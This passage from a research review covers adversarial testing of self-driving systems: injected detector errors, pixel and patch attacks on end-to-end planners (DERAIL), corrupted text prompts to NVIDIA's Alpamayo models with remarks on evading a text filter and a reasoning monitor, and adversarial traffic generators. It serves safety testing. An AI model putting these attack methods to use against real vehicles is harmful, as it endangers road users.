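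Most of these errors scored above the 99th percentile of BEVFusion's results on held-out nuScenes drives. Most of those optimised for NDS-t scored higher than BEVFusion had on any drive in the validation set. The comparison probably favours the injected errors somewhat, because real streets contain many distant and half-hidden cars, and because the injected errors left every vehicle's size and speed exactly right, which raises NDS. Even so, nobody would have expected a crash from a score of 0.98.

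### How likely are these errors?

Sadeghi and colleagues tested how precisely each error had to be arranged to cause a collision by randomly removing or restoring some detections and randomly shifting positions. As these changes grew, the share of drives that still ended in a collision fell quickly, while the perception scores stayed high for longer. Most errors that resemble the harmful ones and have similar scores are therefore harmless.

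The error model nevertheless rated the failures as fairly typical of BEVFusion. The model gives a probability density for one exact sequence of errors, while the chance of a collision depends on the combined probability of all the sequences that cause one. A sequence that causes a collision can therefore be as plausible as any other, even if such sequences are very rare as a group. Nobody could calculate the group's combined probability. The 100 random draws without a collision only bound it at about 3% in each scenario, which is far too loose to show whether a car is safe.

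The left-turn failure's isolation also makes it hard for an adversary to exploit. An attacker would have to make a real detector misplace a car by a few centimetres in particular frames, and a slightly different set of errors would probably do nothing. The study does not show that any printed pattern or projected light can achieve this. An attacker who can alter the detector's output directly could introduce these errors, but could also remove the oncoming car from the output.

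Both planners in this study were conventional rather than learned. One optimises a trajectory mathematically, and the other follows a path and sets its speed with a standard formula for keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead. Sadeghi and colleagues exclude end-to-end systems, which have no list of detected vehicles to tamper with. The results show that tiny perception errors can lead a conventional planner to collide, but not whether a learned planner would be more or less sensitive. The other vehicles followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car. The team saw little difference in a full closed-loop simulation, but human drivers might have avoided some of these collisions.

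### What detector scores can predict

Detector scores are reasonably useful for choosing between detectors. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) put 16 detectors into a complete driving system in CARLA and compared each detector's scores with how well the car drove. NDS correlated with driving performance better than average precision did. They advise against relying only on newer scores that weight each error by its presumed importance to a planner.

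A correlation across detectors is weak evidence about the worst case for any one of them. The left-turn collision shows that no NDS threshold below 0.98 is safe, at least for that planner, and the original RP2 sign shows that a high miss rate need not lead to a violation. To predict whether a car will stop for a doctored sign, a tester needs the miss rate at distances beyond the car's stopping distance, the length of the unbroken runs of misses, and the settings of the tracker or memory. For a false sign, the tester needs the distance at which the detector first reports it, and an average over frames provides none of this information.

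Scores for planned trajectories have similar limits. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) found that scores on recorded data correlate with closed-loop results even less than earlier studies had reported. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight driving models and found that NAVSIM's combined score predicted closed-loop performance much better (a rank correlation of 0.90) than its collision score alone (0.45).

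No independent team seems to have repeated either the 2023 stop-sign drives or the tests on four commercial cars. The DiffSign study comes closest, but it creates signs instead of hiding them, and two of its researchers also worked on both earlier studies. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) cite the 2023 result as a reason to test on moving hardware. Their small robot cars follow a marked road at 1–2 m/s and have no tracker, so a neural network's output goes almost directly to the steering. Altered images and projected lane markings made the robots steer clearly off course. This is consistent with the tracker having protected the simulated cars, but doesn't test that explanation, because the robot tests didn't involve stop signs.

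Good detection also can't prevent failures that begin in the planner. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) ran 20,635 tests on Baidu Apollo and found 520 hazardous behaviours, which they traced to 15 root causes in its planning software. After they patched four of these causes, the hazards they had caused disappeared without any change to the detector.

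## How do end-to-end planners hold up?

End-to-end planners lack the separate tracker that made up for many of the detector's misses in the simulated stop-sign drives, so a disturbance in the camera images can directly alter the planned trajectory. Teams that attacked such planners in 2026 worsened the performance of every model they tested. But most of their attacks require the ability to alter the camera feed or the text the software sends the model, and many of the results come from scoring single plans against recorded traffic.

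### Choosing among candidate trajectories

The DiffusionDrive and GTRS planners pick the highest-scoring trajectory from a fixed set. DiffusionDrive has 20 typical trajectories, which it refines in two steps, and the three GTRS versions have 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. This design is still current. *SparseDriveV2* (2026), whose subtitle begins "Scoring is All You Need", presents a planner that had the best closed-loop driving score of the eight compared in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*

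For an invented example, suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph and its planner has only three candidates.

| Candidate | Distance covered in 4 s | Score, clean image | Score, altered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake to a halt | 26 m | 2.00 | 1.83 |
| Continue at 30 mph | 54 m | 1.80 | 1.98 |
| Swerve right | 45 m | 0.50 | 0.48 |

With the clean image, braking has the highest score by 0.20 and the car stops. The altered image changes each score by at most 0.18, but it lowers the score for braking and raises the one for "continue" enough to put "continue" ahead. The planner follows the highest-scoring option rather than blending the two, so the end of the plan moves 28 m down the road.

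A faint image change can have this effect because an image contains so many values. The front camera in the tests below records 900 × 1600 pixels with three colour values each, or about 4.3 million values. Suppose changing one value by one level shifts the gap between the top two scores by 10⁻⁸. An adversary who moves every value by 8 levels in the harmful direction shifts the gap by 4.32 million × 8 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 0.35, which reverses the order. Random noise of the same strength would typically shift it by about 0.0002, because most of the individual effects cancel.

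The adversary needs a gradient to find the harmful direction, and picking the highest-scoring candidate doesn't provide one. Bouzidi and colleagues therefore use a weighted average of all the candidates when designing the attack. If each weight is proportional to e raised to the candidate's score, the average distance in the example rises smoothly from 39.3 m to 41.5 m, so projected gradient descent can be used. The planner still picks a single candidate during the test.

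The lead that matters for safety is the chosen trajectory's lead over the best-scoring dangerous candidate, since the runner-up among 16,384 trajectories may be an almost identical stop. If a change of size Δ in the image features can move any score by at most LΔ, an adversary can close a gap of at most 2LΔ, by lowering one score and raising the other, so a larger lead rules out a switch to the dangerous candidate. Bouzidi and colleagues state the converse, that any feature change larger than the lead divided by 2L is sufficient to cause a switch, but their proof shows only that exceeding this size is necessary. They report no measurements of the leads, so the evidence that these are small comes from their attacks.

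### How NAVSIM scores a plan

Bouzidi and colleagues ran their attacks on NAVSIM. The planner proposes a single four-second trajectory, and, as *S2Planner* (2026) explains, a controller then steers a simulated car along it through the recorded traffic. The score in the benchmark's first version is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

NC falls to zero if the car causes a collision, and DAC falls to zero if it leaves the drivable area. The other terms reward progress along the route (EP), a safe time to collision (TTC) and comfort (C). A safe, comfortable plan with a progress score of 0.8 gets (4 + 5 + 2)/12 ≈ 0.92, but it would get zero if it caused a collision.

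Because the recorded traffic can't react, a recorded vehicle may drive into the planner's car after it has stopped. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, doesn't count some of these collisions, such as those that happen while the planner's car is standing still.

Neither version of NAVSIM's score includes a stop-sign rule, though the second adds traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. A planner could drive through a stop sign at an empty junction without losing points, so NAVSIM cannot test the safety property used as the main example so far.

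### Steering the choice towards a crash

In June 2026, Bouzidi and colleagues presented DERAIL, a white-box attack on DiffusionDrive and the three GTRS planners. It alters only the front camera's image, by at most 8/255 per value, and computes a new perturbation for each scene in 20 gradient steps.

The attack's objective has three terms. The first rewards plans that go far forward without moving sideways, the second rewards sideways movement, and the third rewards lost progress and abrupt changes of speed. None requires the correct trajectory or the positions of other vehicles. The team compared DERAIL with three generic attacks under the same limit on pixel changes. One maximises the planner's training error, and another distorts the image features. The third, DP-Attacker, comes from research on robot arms and maximises the error in the planner's training-mode loss.

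| Planner | Score, clean | Score, DERAIL | Collisions, clean | Collisions, strongest generic attack | Collisions, DERAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.91 | 0.37 | 1.0% | 21.0% | 38.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 0.78 | 0.16 | 11.3% | 29.8% | 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 0.83 | 0.22 | 9.5% | 30.8% | 45.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.83 | 0.50 | 7.9% | 8.0% | 25.8% |

DERAIL reduced the planners' scores by 40% to 80%. The comparison with three generic attacks is probably the most useful result for testers. Those attacks caused almost no extra collisions for GTRS-Dense, so a tester who had tried only them might have called it robust, but DERAIL more than tripled its collision rate. The attack that distorts image features didn't lower DiffusionDrive's score at all. The paper's text gives DP-Attacker's score reductions as 16% to 34%, but the results table lists 45% for GTRS-Aug.

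On two driving logs, DERAIL's gradients pointed partly the same way as those of an objective built specifically to cause collisions (average cosine similarities of 0.35 and 0.50, where 1 means an identical direction), while DP-Attacker's similarities were close to zero. Most of DERAIL's alignment comes from its forward term. Without that term, DiffusionDrive's collision rate in a smaller test fell from 63% to 41%. Leaving out the braking term raised the collision rate for three of the four planners, which makes sense because a car that brakes hits fewer things ahead of it. Testers interested only in collisions would therefore do better to leave out the braking term.

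Several details affect how to read the table:

- The clean collision rates of the GTRS planners look high. The eight planners in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* all had collision sub-scores of at least 97.8%, which implies collisions in roughly 2% of scenes or fewer. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports an overall score of 94.6 out of 100 for a recent camera-only planner, well above the clean GTRS scores here.
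- The attack hadn't reached its full strength. On GTRS-Aug, again in a smaller test, 5 gradient steps gave a collision rate of 32% and 50 steps gave 61%.
- Much weaker perturbations also worked. With a limit of 2/255, GTRS-Aug's collision rate was 30%, compared with 51% at 8/255 and 11% without an attack.
- The paper's attack success rate of 100% on every planner counts any fall in the score as a success, however small.

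The number of candidate trajectories doesn't explain which planners resisted attack best. Bouzidi and colleagues argue that a dense set contains more dangerous trajectories that score close to the top one, yet GTRS-Dense has the largest set and held up best. They credit its multiple scoring heads, which make separate predictions for factors such as collisions and progress, but GTRS-Aug also has such heads and lost 73% of its score. These heads all use the same image features, so one perturbation can cause errors in all of them at once.

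Computing a perturbation takes one to two seconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels 13 to 27 m. An adversary could avoid the delay by preparing one perturbation in advance and adding it to every frame. In a smaller test, DiffusionDrive collided in 35% of scenes under this attack, compared with 44% when a perturbation was computed for each frame. The single perturbation affected GTRS-Dense much less. That planner collided in 15% of scenes, compared with 37% under per-frame perturbations and 11% with no attack.

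### Patches on other vehicles

Bouzidi and colleagues also tested a patch meant to represent a printed pattern on the back of another vehicle. They added the patch to recorded images with software instead of printing it, and used the dataset's 3D annotations to position it. The patch was centred on the nearest suitable vehicle 5 to 10 m away, at half the vehicle's apparent width and height.

The first results come from a single driving log. DiffusionDrive's collision rate rose from 16.7% to 33.3%, and GTRS-Dense's from 8.3% to 33.3%. Every rate is a multiple of one twelfth, so the log probably supplied only 12 scenes. DiffusionDrive would then have gone from two collisions to four, and would have had three with a patch of random texture. The text describes collision rates under the random patch as unchanged for all four planners, which doesn't match the figure for DiffusionDrive.

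The test on half of the benchmark's logs is more informative.

| Planner | Collisions, clean | Collisions, random patch | Collisions, DERAIL patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The patch clearly harmed DiffusionDrive and GTRS-Aug, but far less than pixel changes across the whole image did. It hardly affected GTRS-DP, the planner most vulnerable to those pixel changes. Meeting the paper's success criterion means little, because even the random patch met it 42% to 55% of the time. Tiny changes in the score are decreases about as often as increases.

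Even these results may overstate what an adversary could achieve. According to the paper's appendix, the team trained a separate patch for each driving log and tested it on scenes from the same log. An adversary who sticks a patch on a van can't train it on the streets and lighting of every later encounter. Printing the pattern and capturing it with a real camera can weaken it further, as happened in the earlier detector tests.

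### Garbled instructions to a model that reasons

*ReasonBreak*, a May 2026 study of NVIDIA's Alpamayo models by Teymoorianfard and colleagues, garbles the text input but not the images, without access to the models' internals.

*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes a system prompt, which gives the language model its role, and a user prompt, which asks for reasoning and then a trajectory. Teymoorianfard and colleagues motivate their attack on this text with errors in speech recognition, but the software supplies the text as a standing instruction, so those errors would not affect it. The motivation fits the navigation commands that the newer Alpamayo 1.5 also accepts. Corrupting those commands changed the planned trajectory in 12.4% of open-loop scenes.

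For the open-loop tests, the team used a best-of-N search on 195 recorded scenes. The search tries random corruptions one at a time and stops at the first that works, or after N = 100 tries. If each corruption had only a 1% chance of working, the search would still succeed 63% of the time. The best-of-100 success rate therefore measures how often an adversary with up to 100 tries succeeds, and is a poor guide to the effect of a single garbled prompt.

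A trajectory attack counts as successful only if it adds enough error to the model's ordinary error:

excess error = error with corrupted text − error with clean text.

Both errors are distances from the human driver's route. If the clean plan is 0.9 m off on average and the corrupted one is 2.1 m off, the excess is 1.2 m, which is above the open-loop threshold of 1 m. If the clean plan is 1.5 m off, the same corrupted plan doesn't count because the excess is only 0.6 m.

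The closed-loop tests used 50 clips in NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator. The model received one random corruption at each step, with no search. An attack counted as successful if the average excess deviation was above a threshold over at least four consecutive steps.

| Test | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open loop, up to 100 tries, over 1 m | 33.6% | 11.5% |
| Average queries to success | 18.6 | 21.5 |
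| Closed loop, no search, over 0.5 m | 72% | 48% |
| Closed loop, no search, over 3 m | 32% | 20% |

Such query counts are close to the measure of effort that Molina-Markham and colleagues wanted, but the averages appear to leave out scenes where all 100 tries failed. With those scenes included, an adversary would need about 216 queries per success on Alpamayo 1 and about 790 on Alpamayo 1.5. These figures are for random guessing, and a guided search might need far fewer queries.

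The 72% figure measures deviation from the human driver's position, not danger. The test compares the two positions at the same instant, so a car that is slightly late also counts as deviating. At 30 mph, a car 0.04 seconds late is half a metre behind, and a delay of about a fifth of a second is enough to reach even the 3 m threshold. A deviation of 3 m to the side, however, would put the car in another lane.

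Actual harm was much rarer. Successful attacks on Alpamayo 1 added three or four collisions across the 50 clips. Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road even with clean text, and some corruptions made it do so less often. When cars left the road or entered the wrong lane with both clean and corrupted text, they did so roughly half a second to a second earlier with corrupted text.

The study also lacks an important control: 100 runs of the clean prompt, to show how often random variation alone would count as a successful attack. Alpamayo generates trajectories with a diffusion process, which normally starts from random noise, and the team acknowledges that simulated drives vary between runs. Two drives with the same clean text could therefore differ by more than half a metre. Subtracting the error of one clean run removes the model's typical error but not this variation, and taking the best of 100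 attempts exaggerates it.

The search changed Alpamayo 1's stated reasoning more easily than its trajectory. It changed the reasoning as a whole in 84% of scenes, but large changes in reasoning often left the trajectory unchanged, and some trajectories moved a long way with little change in the reasoning. A monitor that read only the reasoning would therefore miss some bad plans and flag some good ones. Clearly written malicious prompts had almost no effect on the trajectory. Instructions in the text seem to have little influence on the model, but unfamiliar spelling disrupts it.

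Teymoorianfard and colleagues also tested a simple text filter. It converts the text to lower case, strips out symbols, tidies the spacing, matches each word to the closest entry in a small vocabulary and restores basic formatting. On Alpamayo 1, the filter reduced the rate of successful changes to the overall reasoning from 83.6% to 42.8%. It also reduced trajectory changes, and it added almost no delay. The remaining rate is surprisingly high for a filter that should restore most of a familiar sentence. Either many corruptions survive the filter, or random variation accounts for part of the measured success.

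The team didn't test the filter against an adversary who knows how it works. Such an adversary could choose misspellings that the filter "corrects" to the wrong word. The software could protect the standing instruction more simply by comparing the text with a stored copy and rejecting any difference. Navigation commands vary, so they would still need a filter.

### An attack that needs only part of the model

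DERAIL requires access to the whole planner. In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) instead assume a gray-box adversary who can compute gradients through the planner's Transformer backbone, which processes the image, but knows nothing about how the rest of the planner turns the backbone's features into a trajectory.

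The method compresses the camera image into a short numerical code and runs an image generator backwards to find the noise that would produce that code. It then makes small changes to this noise and to the generator's path from noise to image, and generates a new image in one step. Over 50 rounds, it adjusts these changes to distort the backbone's features as much as possible, with extra weight on the road and the areas the model attends to most. The method sets no fixed limit on how much each pixel can change, but the resulting image looks much more natural than one with ordinary adversarial noise.

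The team tested it in closed loop on SimLingo, a vision-language-action model, over ten routes in the CARLA simulator.

| Attack | Route completed | Average off-road rate | Average collisions | Routes on which the car got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| One gradient step | 42% | 15% | 2.7 | 70% |
| Projected gradient descent | 23% | 16% | 2.4 | 70% |
| Natural-looking colour changes | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% |
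| Adversarial flow matching | 17% | 40% | 1.5 | 60% |

The colour changes would be the strongest attack by route completion alone, but they only kept the car from setting off. Flow matching sent the car off the road most often, but both gradient attacks caused more collisions. The main advantage of flow matching is that people are less likely to notice the altered images.

These results partly conflict with those of Bouzidi and colleagues, who found that distorting image features had no effect on DiffusionDrive. Flow matching also distorts features without using the planned trajectory, but it badly disrupted SimLingo. The two studies used different planners and different limits on how much the image could change, so whether an attack needs a safety-directed objective may depend on the planner.

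Flow matching takes about 6.7 seconds per image, during which a car at 30 mph travels 90 m. That is too slow to attack each frame live in real traffic, though a simulator can be paused. Zeng and colleagues suggest injecting a prepared image at a critical moment or printing the pattern on a billboard, but they tested neither on a real road. In their closed-loop test, they attacked once every ten frames and called this "temporal persistence", so it is unclear whether the nine frames in between were clean.

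They also argue that an adversary needs to know only that the target contains a Transformer. Their transfer tests don't support this well. Images designed against SimLingo caused a failure in only 13% of trials on TransFuser, an older planner that combines cameras with lidar. Images designed against TransFuser caused SimLingo to fail in 47% of trials, but all six attacks in that comparison scored between 45% and 51%. The colour-change attack reached 45% on SimLingo with images designed for TransFuser, but only 25% to 32% with images designed for SimLingo. An attack should not work better on a model it wasn't designed for. SimLingo may have driven badly on those images regardless of the attack, and a test with unaltered copies would show whether it did.

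### From one bad plan to a bad drive

A collision in NAVSIM means that the car would crash if it followed one plan for up to four seconds. Real planners replace their plans much sooner. At ten plans a second, a typical rate in closed-loop benchmarks, a car at 30 mph follows each plan for only 1.3 m. A single altered frame would therefore do little harm unless the error affected later plans. But an adversary who controls the camera feed can alter every frame, and the fixed perturbations suggest that this doesn't require new computation for each one.

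NAVSIM scores correlate strongly with closed-loop results, but this correlation was measured on eight planners that were not under attack, all with collision sub-scores between 97.8% and 99.5%. We can't infer from it whether a planner with a 40% collision rate under attack would crash on 40% of drives, nearly all of them or very few.

The flow-matching drives are better evidence that altered images can ruin a whole drive, but they cover one model on ten routes. *AD²* also tests complete drives in traffic, but with a much weaker adversary, who has only restricted black-box access and interferes with the camera either continuously or at intervals. According to its survey of earlier attacks on complete end-to-end systems, one used closed-loop drives without traffic and another used recorded data.

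White-box results are more relevant to cars whose planners are built on public models. Bouzidi and colleagues report almost no transfer between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners, though they give no figures. Attacks transferred slightly between GTRS planners, which share an image-processing network. A perturbation designed for GTRS-DP raised GTRS-Dense's collision rate from 6% to 10%. A secret, unusual design therefore gives some protection against current attacks. A manufacturer that builds on a public model, such as one of NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, has less protection.

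None of these studies attacked a modular system and an end-to-end planner under the same conditions, so they can't show which design is safer. DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners lack a geometric check that would reject a plan leading into another vehicle. Bouzidi and colleagues recommend adding one but didn't test it. The check would need to locate the other vehicle with a sensor the adversary can't alter, such as radar, because a check based on the same camera images could fail along with the planner.

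## What do hostile manoeuvres by other road users reveal?

To look for hostile manoeuvres, a tester uses the search methods described earlier but varies another vehicle's path instead of an image. The allowed paths must be physically possible, because no planner could avoid a car that can jump sideways. A competent driver must also be able to avoid the crash, or the search will find paths that simply ram the planner's car.

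Whether a crash is avoidable depends on what we assume about the driver. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph when another car cuts in ahead of it, going 5 m/s slower. A driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 6.0 m/s² gets 7.1 m closer before the speeds match, so the gap must be at least that long. A driver who reacts in half a second needs only 4.6 m. A driver who knew about the manoeuvre in advance could slow down early and avoid the crash at any gap.

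### Searching over paths directly

*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) altered the path of a vehicle near the self-driving car in recorded traffic scenes. A search chose the vehicle's acceleration and how quickly its path bent at each time step. A kinematic bicycle model, which simplifies a car to one front wheel and one rear wheel, turned these numbers into a path, so the vehicle couldn't slide sideways. The team then simulated what the lidar would detect and ran a complete driving system on the result.

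AdvSim also rejects any path that would make the altered vehicle collide with the human driver's car on its recorded route. That route therefore stays safe, but expecting a planner to match it assumes the planner knows in advance how the altered vehicle will move. The human driver never faced the altered vehicle and might have driven differently if they had.

The team tested four systems by letting each make one five-second plan. The search raised collisions from 20.4% to 25.2% of scenes for a simple imitation learner, and from 8.5% to 32.0% for P3, the system that collided least in the original scenes. P3 collided in 6.8% of the scenes found against the imitation learner, which is below its rate in the original scenes, so a tester who reused them as a fixed test set would have missed most of P3's failures.

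When the search could alter five vehicles instead of one, P3's collision rate fell to 26.9%. An adversary with five vehicles could leave four of them on their recorded paths, so the true worst-case collision rate can't be lower than with one. The search was less effective in the larger space, probably because it had too few feasible paths to choose from, as Wang, Pun and colleagues suggest.

### Searching a model of ordinary traffic

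A physically possible path can still look nothing like driving. STRIVE, the method that Rempe, Philion and colleagues introduced in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2022), addresses this by searching inside a neural network trained on recorded traffic. The network turns a short code for each vehicle into a future path and estimates how likely each code is. The search works as follows:

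1. Find the codes that reproduce a recorded scene.
2. Change them to bring some vehicle closer to the planner's car, with penalties for unlikely codes and for collisions between other vehicles.
3. Run the planner in the new traffic, and repeat until it crashes or the search gives up.
4. After a crash, keep the other vehicles on their paths and search for a path that would have kept the planner's car safe. Discard the scene if there seems to be none.

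STRIVE gives each vehicle a weight that grows as the vehicle approaches the planner's car, so the attacker isn't chosen in advance. As a vehicle's weight rises, STRIVE relaxes the penalty for unlikely behaviour, which the team found necessary because the training data contained no collisions. The traffic model therefore constrains the other vehicles more than the attacker, although a bicycle model still keeps the attacker's motion physically possible.

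A rule-based planner with perfect perception crashed in 27.4% of the altered scenes, compared with 1.2% of the originals. Rempe and colleagues found a safe response to 86.8% of the crashes. Many crashes exposed a real flaw in the planner, which could not change lanes.

STRIVE's attackers accelerated about half as hard as those from a direct search in the style of AdvSim (0.98 against 2.00 m/s²) when both methods targeted a car that replayed its recorded path. A safe response existed in 83.5% of cases for STRIVE and 73.4% for the direct search. This is good evidence that the traffic model makes attacks look more natural. But the comparison is not a fair test of AdvSim's approach to avoidability. AdvSim forbids the attacker to touch the car's recorded path, and a car that replays that path can only crash on it.

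### Tests of end-to-end planners

End-to-end planners need camera images of the altered traffic, which *Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) generates with a video model. It picks a random vehicle in a nuScenes scene and draws candidate paths for it from a diffusion model of ordinary driving. It simulates and scores these paths, favouring close encounters without contact, then adds noise to the best ones and refines them over several rounds. Generating video only for the final path saves a great deal of computation. Like AdvSim, *Challenger* discards a scene unless the recorded route remains safe.

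The team tested four planners on 156 adversarial scenes. The table shows the share of plans that led to a collision, averaged over horizons of one, two and three seconds. The middle column shows results for a control condition, in which the video model redrew the original scenes without changing the traffic.

| Planner | Original video | Redrawn video | Adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% |
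| VAD | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% |
| SparseDrive | 0.11% | 0.16% | 1.03% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.10% | 0.16% | 1.67% |

Adversarial traffic raised collision rates to 7 to 19 times those in the redrawn video, so flaws in the generated images explain little of the increase. In one failure, UniAD predicted that a car overtaking on the right would turn right, as cars in that lane usually did in the training data, and did not yield to it.

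The test is open-loop, and the attacker doesn't react to the planner. One of Challenger's manoeuvres is tailgating, so a planner that brakes slightly harder than the human did could be hit from behind when a real driver following it would have slowed down. This collision is counted in the results as a failure of the planner.

Xu and colleagues also report that when one planner fails in a scene, others often fail in it too, at rates of 45% to 85%. These rates alone do not show a shared weakness, because a scene contains about 39 test frames and a collision in any one of them counts as a failure. If UniAD's 3.95% collision rate applied independently to each frame, UniAD would fail in 79% of scenes anyway. Showing a shared weakness would require a comparison with scenes that were not selected because another planner failed in them.

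Geng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Driving in Corner Case*, tested UniAD and VAD, both published in 2023, in closed loop on more than 500 traffic segments recorded by Waymo. Each test has two runs. In the first, the surrounding traffic replays the recording while the planner drives on generated images, and the platform stores its path. A prediction model then proposes 32 paths for a nearby vehicle, and the platform picks the one with the highest score:

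score = p · c^w · e^(−uJ), with c = γ^(t−1).

Here p is the path's predicted probability, t is the time step at which it would hit the planner's stored path, J measures jerkiness, w and u are weights, and γ is a number below 1. In the second run the vehicle follows this path while the planner drives again.

| Planner | Segments completed, replayed traffic | Segments completed, adversarial traffic | Driving score, replayed | Driving score, adversarial |
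|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 86.7% | 39.8% | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| VAD | 80.6% | 40.8% | 0.62 | 0.34 |

The drop is large, but it is unclear how much of it is the planners' fault. Geng and colleagues do not describe checking whether the crashes were avoidable, and their score favours early crashes. If γ is 0.9, w is 1 and each step lasts a tenth of a second, a crash after one second scores about eight times as high as an equally plausible crash after three. Early crashes also leave the planner less time to respond. The planners replanned only twice a second, so a car at 30 mph would travel 6.7 m between plans.

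The generated images may have contributed to the drop between the two runs. On nuScenes scenes, UniAD's detection accuracy (mAP) was 37.9% with real images and 18.5% with generated ones. Both runs used generated images, so the images can't explain the whole drop, but a planner with poor detection may handle ordinary traffic and still detect a sudden cut-in too late.

### When does a crash count against the planner?

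Legal blame is a poor criterion for testing a planner. Another driver who runs a red light is at fault, but we still want the planner to brake if there is time. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead ask whether a careful and competent driver would have avoided the crash. The idea comes from UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. There are several computer models of such a driver, which differ mainly in how quickly the driver reacts and how hard they brake.

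The CARS method trains an attacker to cause crashes that a reference driver would have avoided. Under the main reference model, 88.7% of the crashes the attacker caused in nuScenes scenes were avoidable. The figure was 79.7% under a Japanese model and 97.1% under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. All three models would have avoided 73.8% of the crashes, and none would have avoided 2.2%. The models disagree on the remaining 24%, so whether those crashes count as avoidable depends on which model the tester chooses. These percentages measure the quality of the tests, not how often the planner fails.

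Xiao and colleagues also report that STRIVE's crashes were rarely avoidable under any of the three models, although the STRIVE paper had found a safe response to most of them. The two studies used different planners and different standards for avoidability. STRIVE searches for a safe path given the attacker's entire future trajectory, whereas the reference driver has to notice the danger first. STRIVE's requirement is much weaker, and AdvSim and Challenger rely on it too.

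The reference drivers have their own limitation, because they respond by braking. At German roundabouts, where vehicles approach from the side, the main model would have avoided only 57.5% of the crashes, and steering might have prevented some of the others. The criterion can also excuse a planner for a danger it helped create. If the planner entered a junction too fast and the comparison begins at that speed, the reference driver may crash as well.

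### How realism changes the worst case

In *Evaluation as Evolution*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much realism reduces an attacker's effectiveness. In closed-loop simulation, they steer a diffusion model of traffic both towards a crash and towards feasible, rule-abiding motion.

| Steering | Runs with a collision | Mean impact speed | Vehicles leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility only | 3.6% | 3.7 m/s | 0.19% |
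| Crash only | 87.9% | 17.0 m/s | 1.44% |
| Both | 51.4% | 2.1 m/s | 0.10% |

Adding the feasibility force removed about two fifths of the collisions and reduced the typical crash from a severe impact to a minor one. Reporting only the 87.9% figure would have greatly overstated the danger from plausible traffic.

Collision rates also don't show how severe the collisions are. With both forces active, a partly learned planner called BITS collided in 25.7% of runs, half the rate of two rule-based planners, but at an average of 19.7 m/s, compared with about 2 m/s for the other two. The rates are all multiples of 1/140, so the average speed for BITS probably comes from around 36 collisions.

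A search confined to typical driving may understate what a malicious driver could do. For that threat, it is better to constrain the search with physical limits and a test of whether the planner could have avoided the collision, since these exclude ramming without assuming that the attacker drives normally.

### Attackers that must obey a rule

Some 2026 methods restrict how the attacker can behave. *KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) rejects any attack that breaks road, traffic-signal or physical constraints, or in which more than one vehicle hits the target. With the road and physical constraints in force, the attack succeeded in 92.4% of scenes, compared with 92.6% overall. But the target in this test was a car replaying its recorded path, which can't dodge, so even orderly driving can hit it. The method also uses up to two supporting vehicles to block the target's escape routes,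 so an attack can obey every rule and still be unavoidable.

Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, require the attacker to stay safe. The attacker drives ahead of several other cars and succeeds if two of them come too close to each other at some point and it never breaks its own safety rule. This definition excludes ramming and describes a malicious driver who wants to cause a pile-up and drive away unharmed.

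One study compared reinforcement learning with the cross-entropy method for finding failures, running 1,000 simulations with each. In a single-lane platoon, the cross-entropy method found about 528 failures and reinforcement learning found 104. On a multi-lane highway, reinforcement learning found 155 and the cross-entropy method 118. However, the reinforcement learning simulations took over three times as long, so the cross-entropy method found more failures per hour. The victim vehicles used adaptive cruise control with a simple lane-changing rule, so the results don't show how a learned planner would respond.

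### Misleading the prediction of a path

An attacker may not need an aggressive manoeuvre, because small deviations in a vehicle's recent path can upset a driving system's prediction of where that vehicle will go next. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) used a white-box gradient attack to alter a vehicle's past acceleration and steering while keeping its motion physically possible.

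At German roundabouts, changes of at most 25 cm raised the average error of the predictor Trajectron++ from 0.12 m to 4.99 m. The error of another predictor, ADAPT, started higher but rose only from 0.54 m to 0.66 m. A tester who compared only their ordinary accuracy would have chosen Trajectron++, even though the changes increased its error far more.

The team's defence, randomized smoothing, averages the predictions for 20 slightly randomised copies of the past path. The best version, which also adds noise during training, cut Trajectron++'s error under this attack to 0.49 m but raised its error without an attack to 0.38 m, about three times the original. The experiments included no planner, so it is unknown whether a prediction that is 5 m off would cause a crash or only brief, needless braking.

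## How can two protections be compared fairly?

MITRE compared its sensor-fusion alarm only with a protection that never alerts. Choosing between two working protections is harder, because an adversary would attack each one differently. Molina-Markham and colleagues therefore argue that a tester must try to defeat each protection separately instead of running the same tests on all of them.

### Why each protection needs its own search

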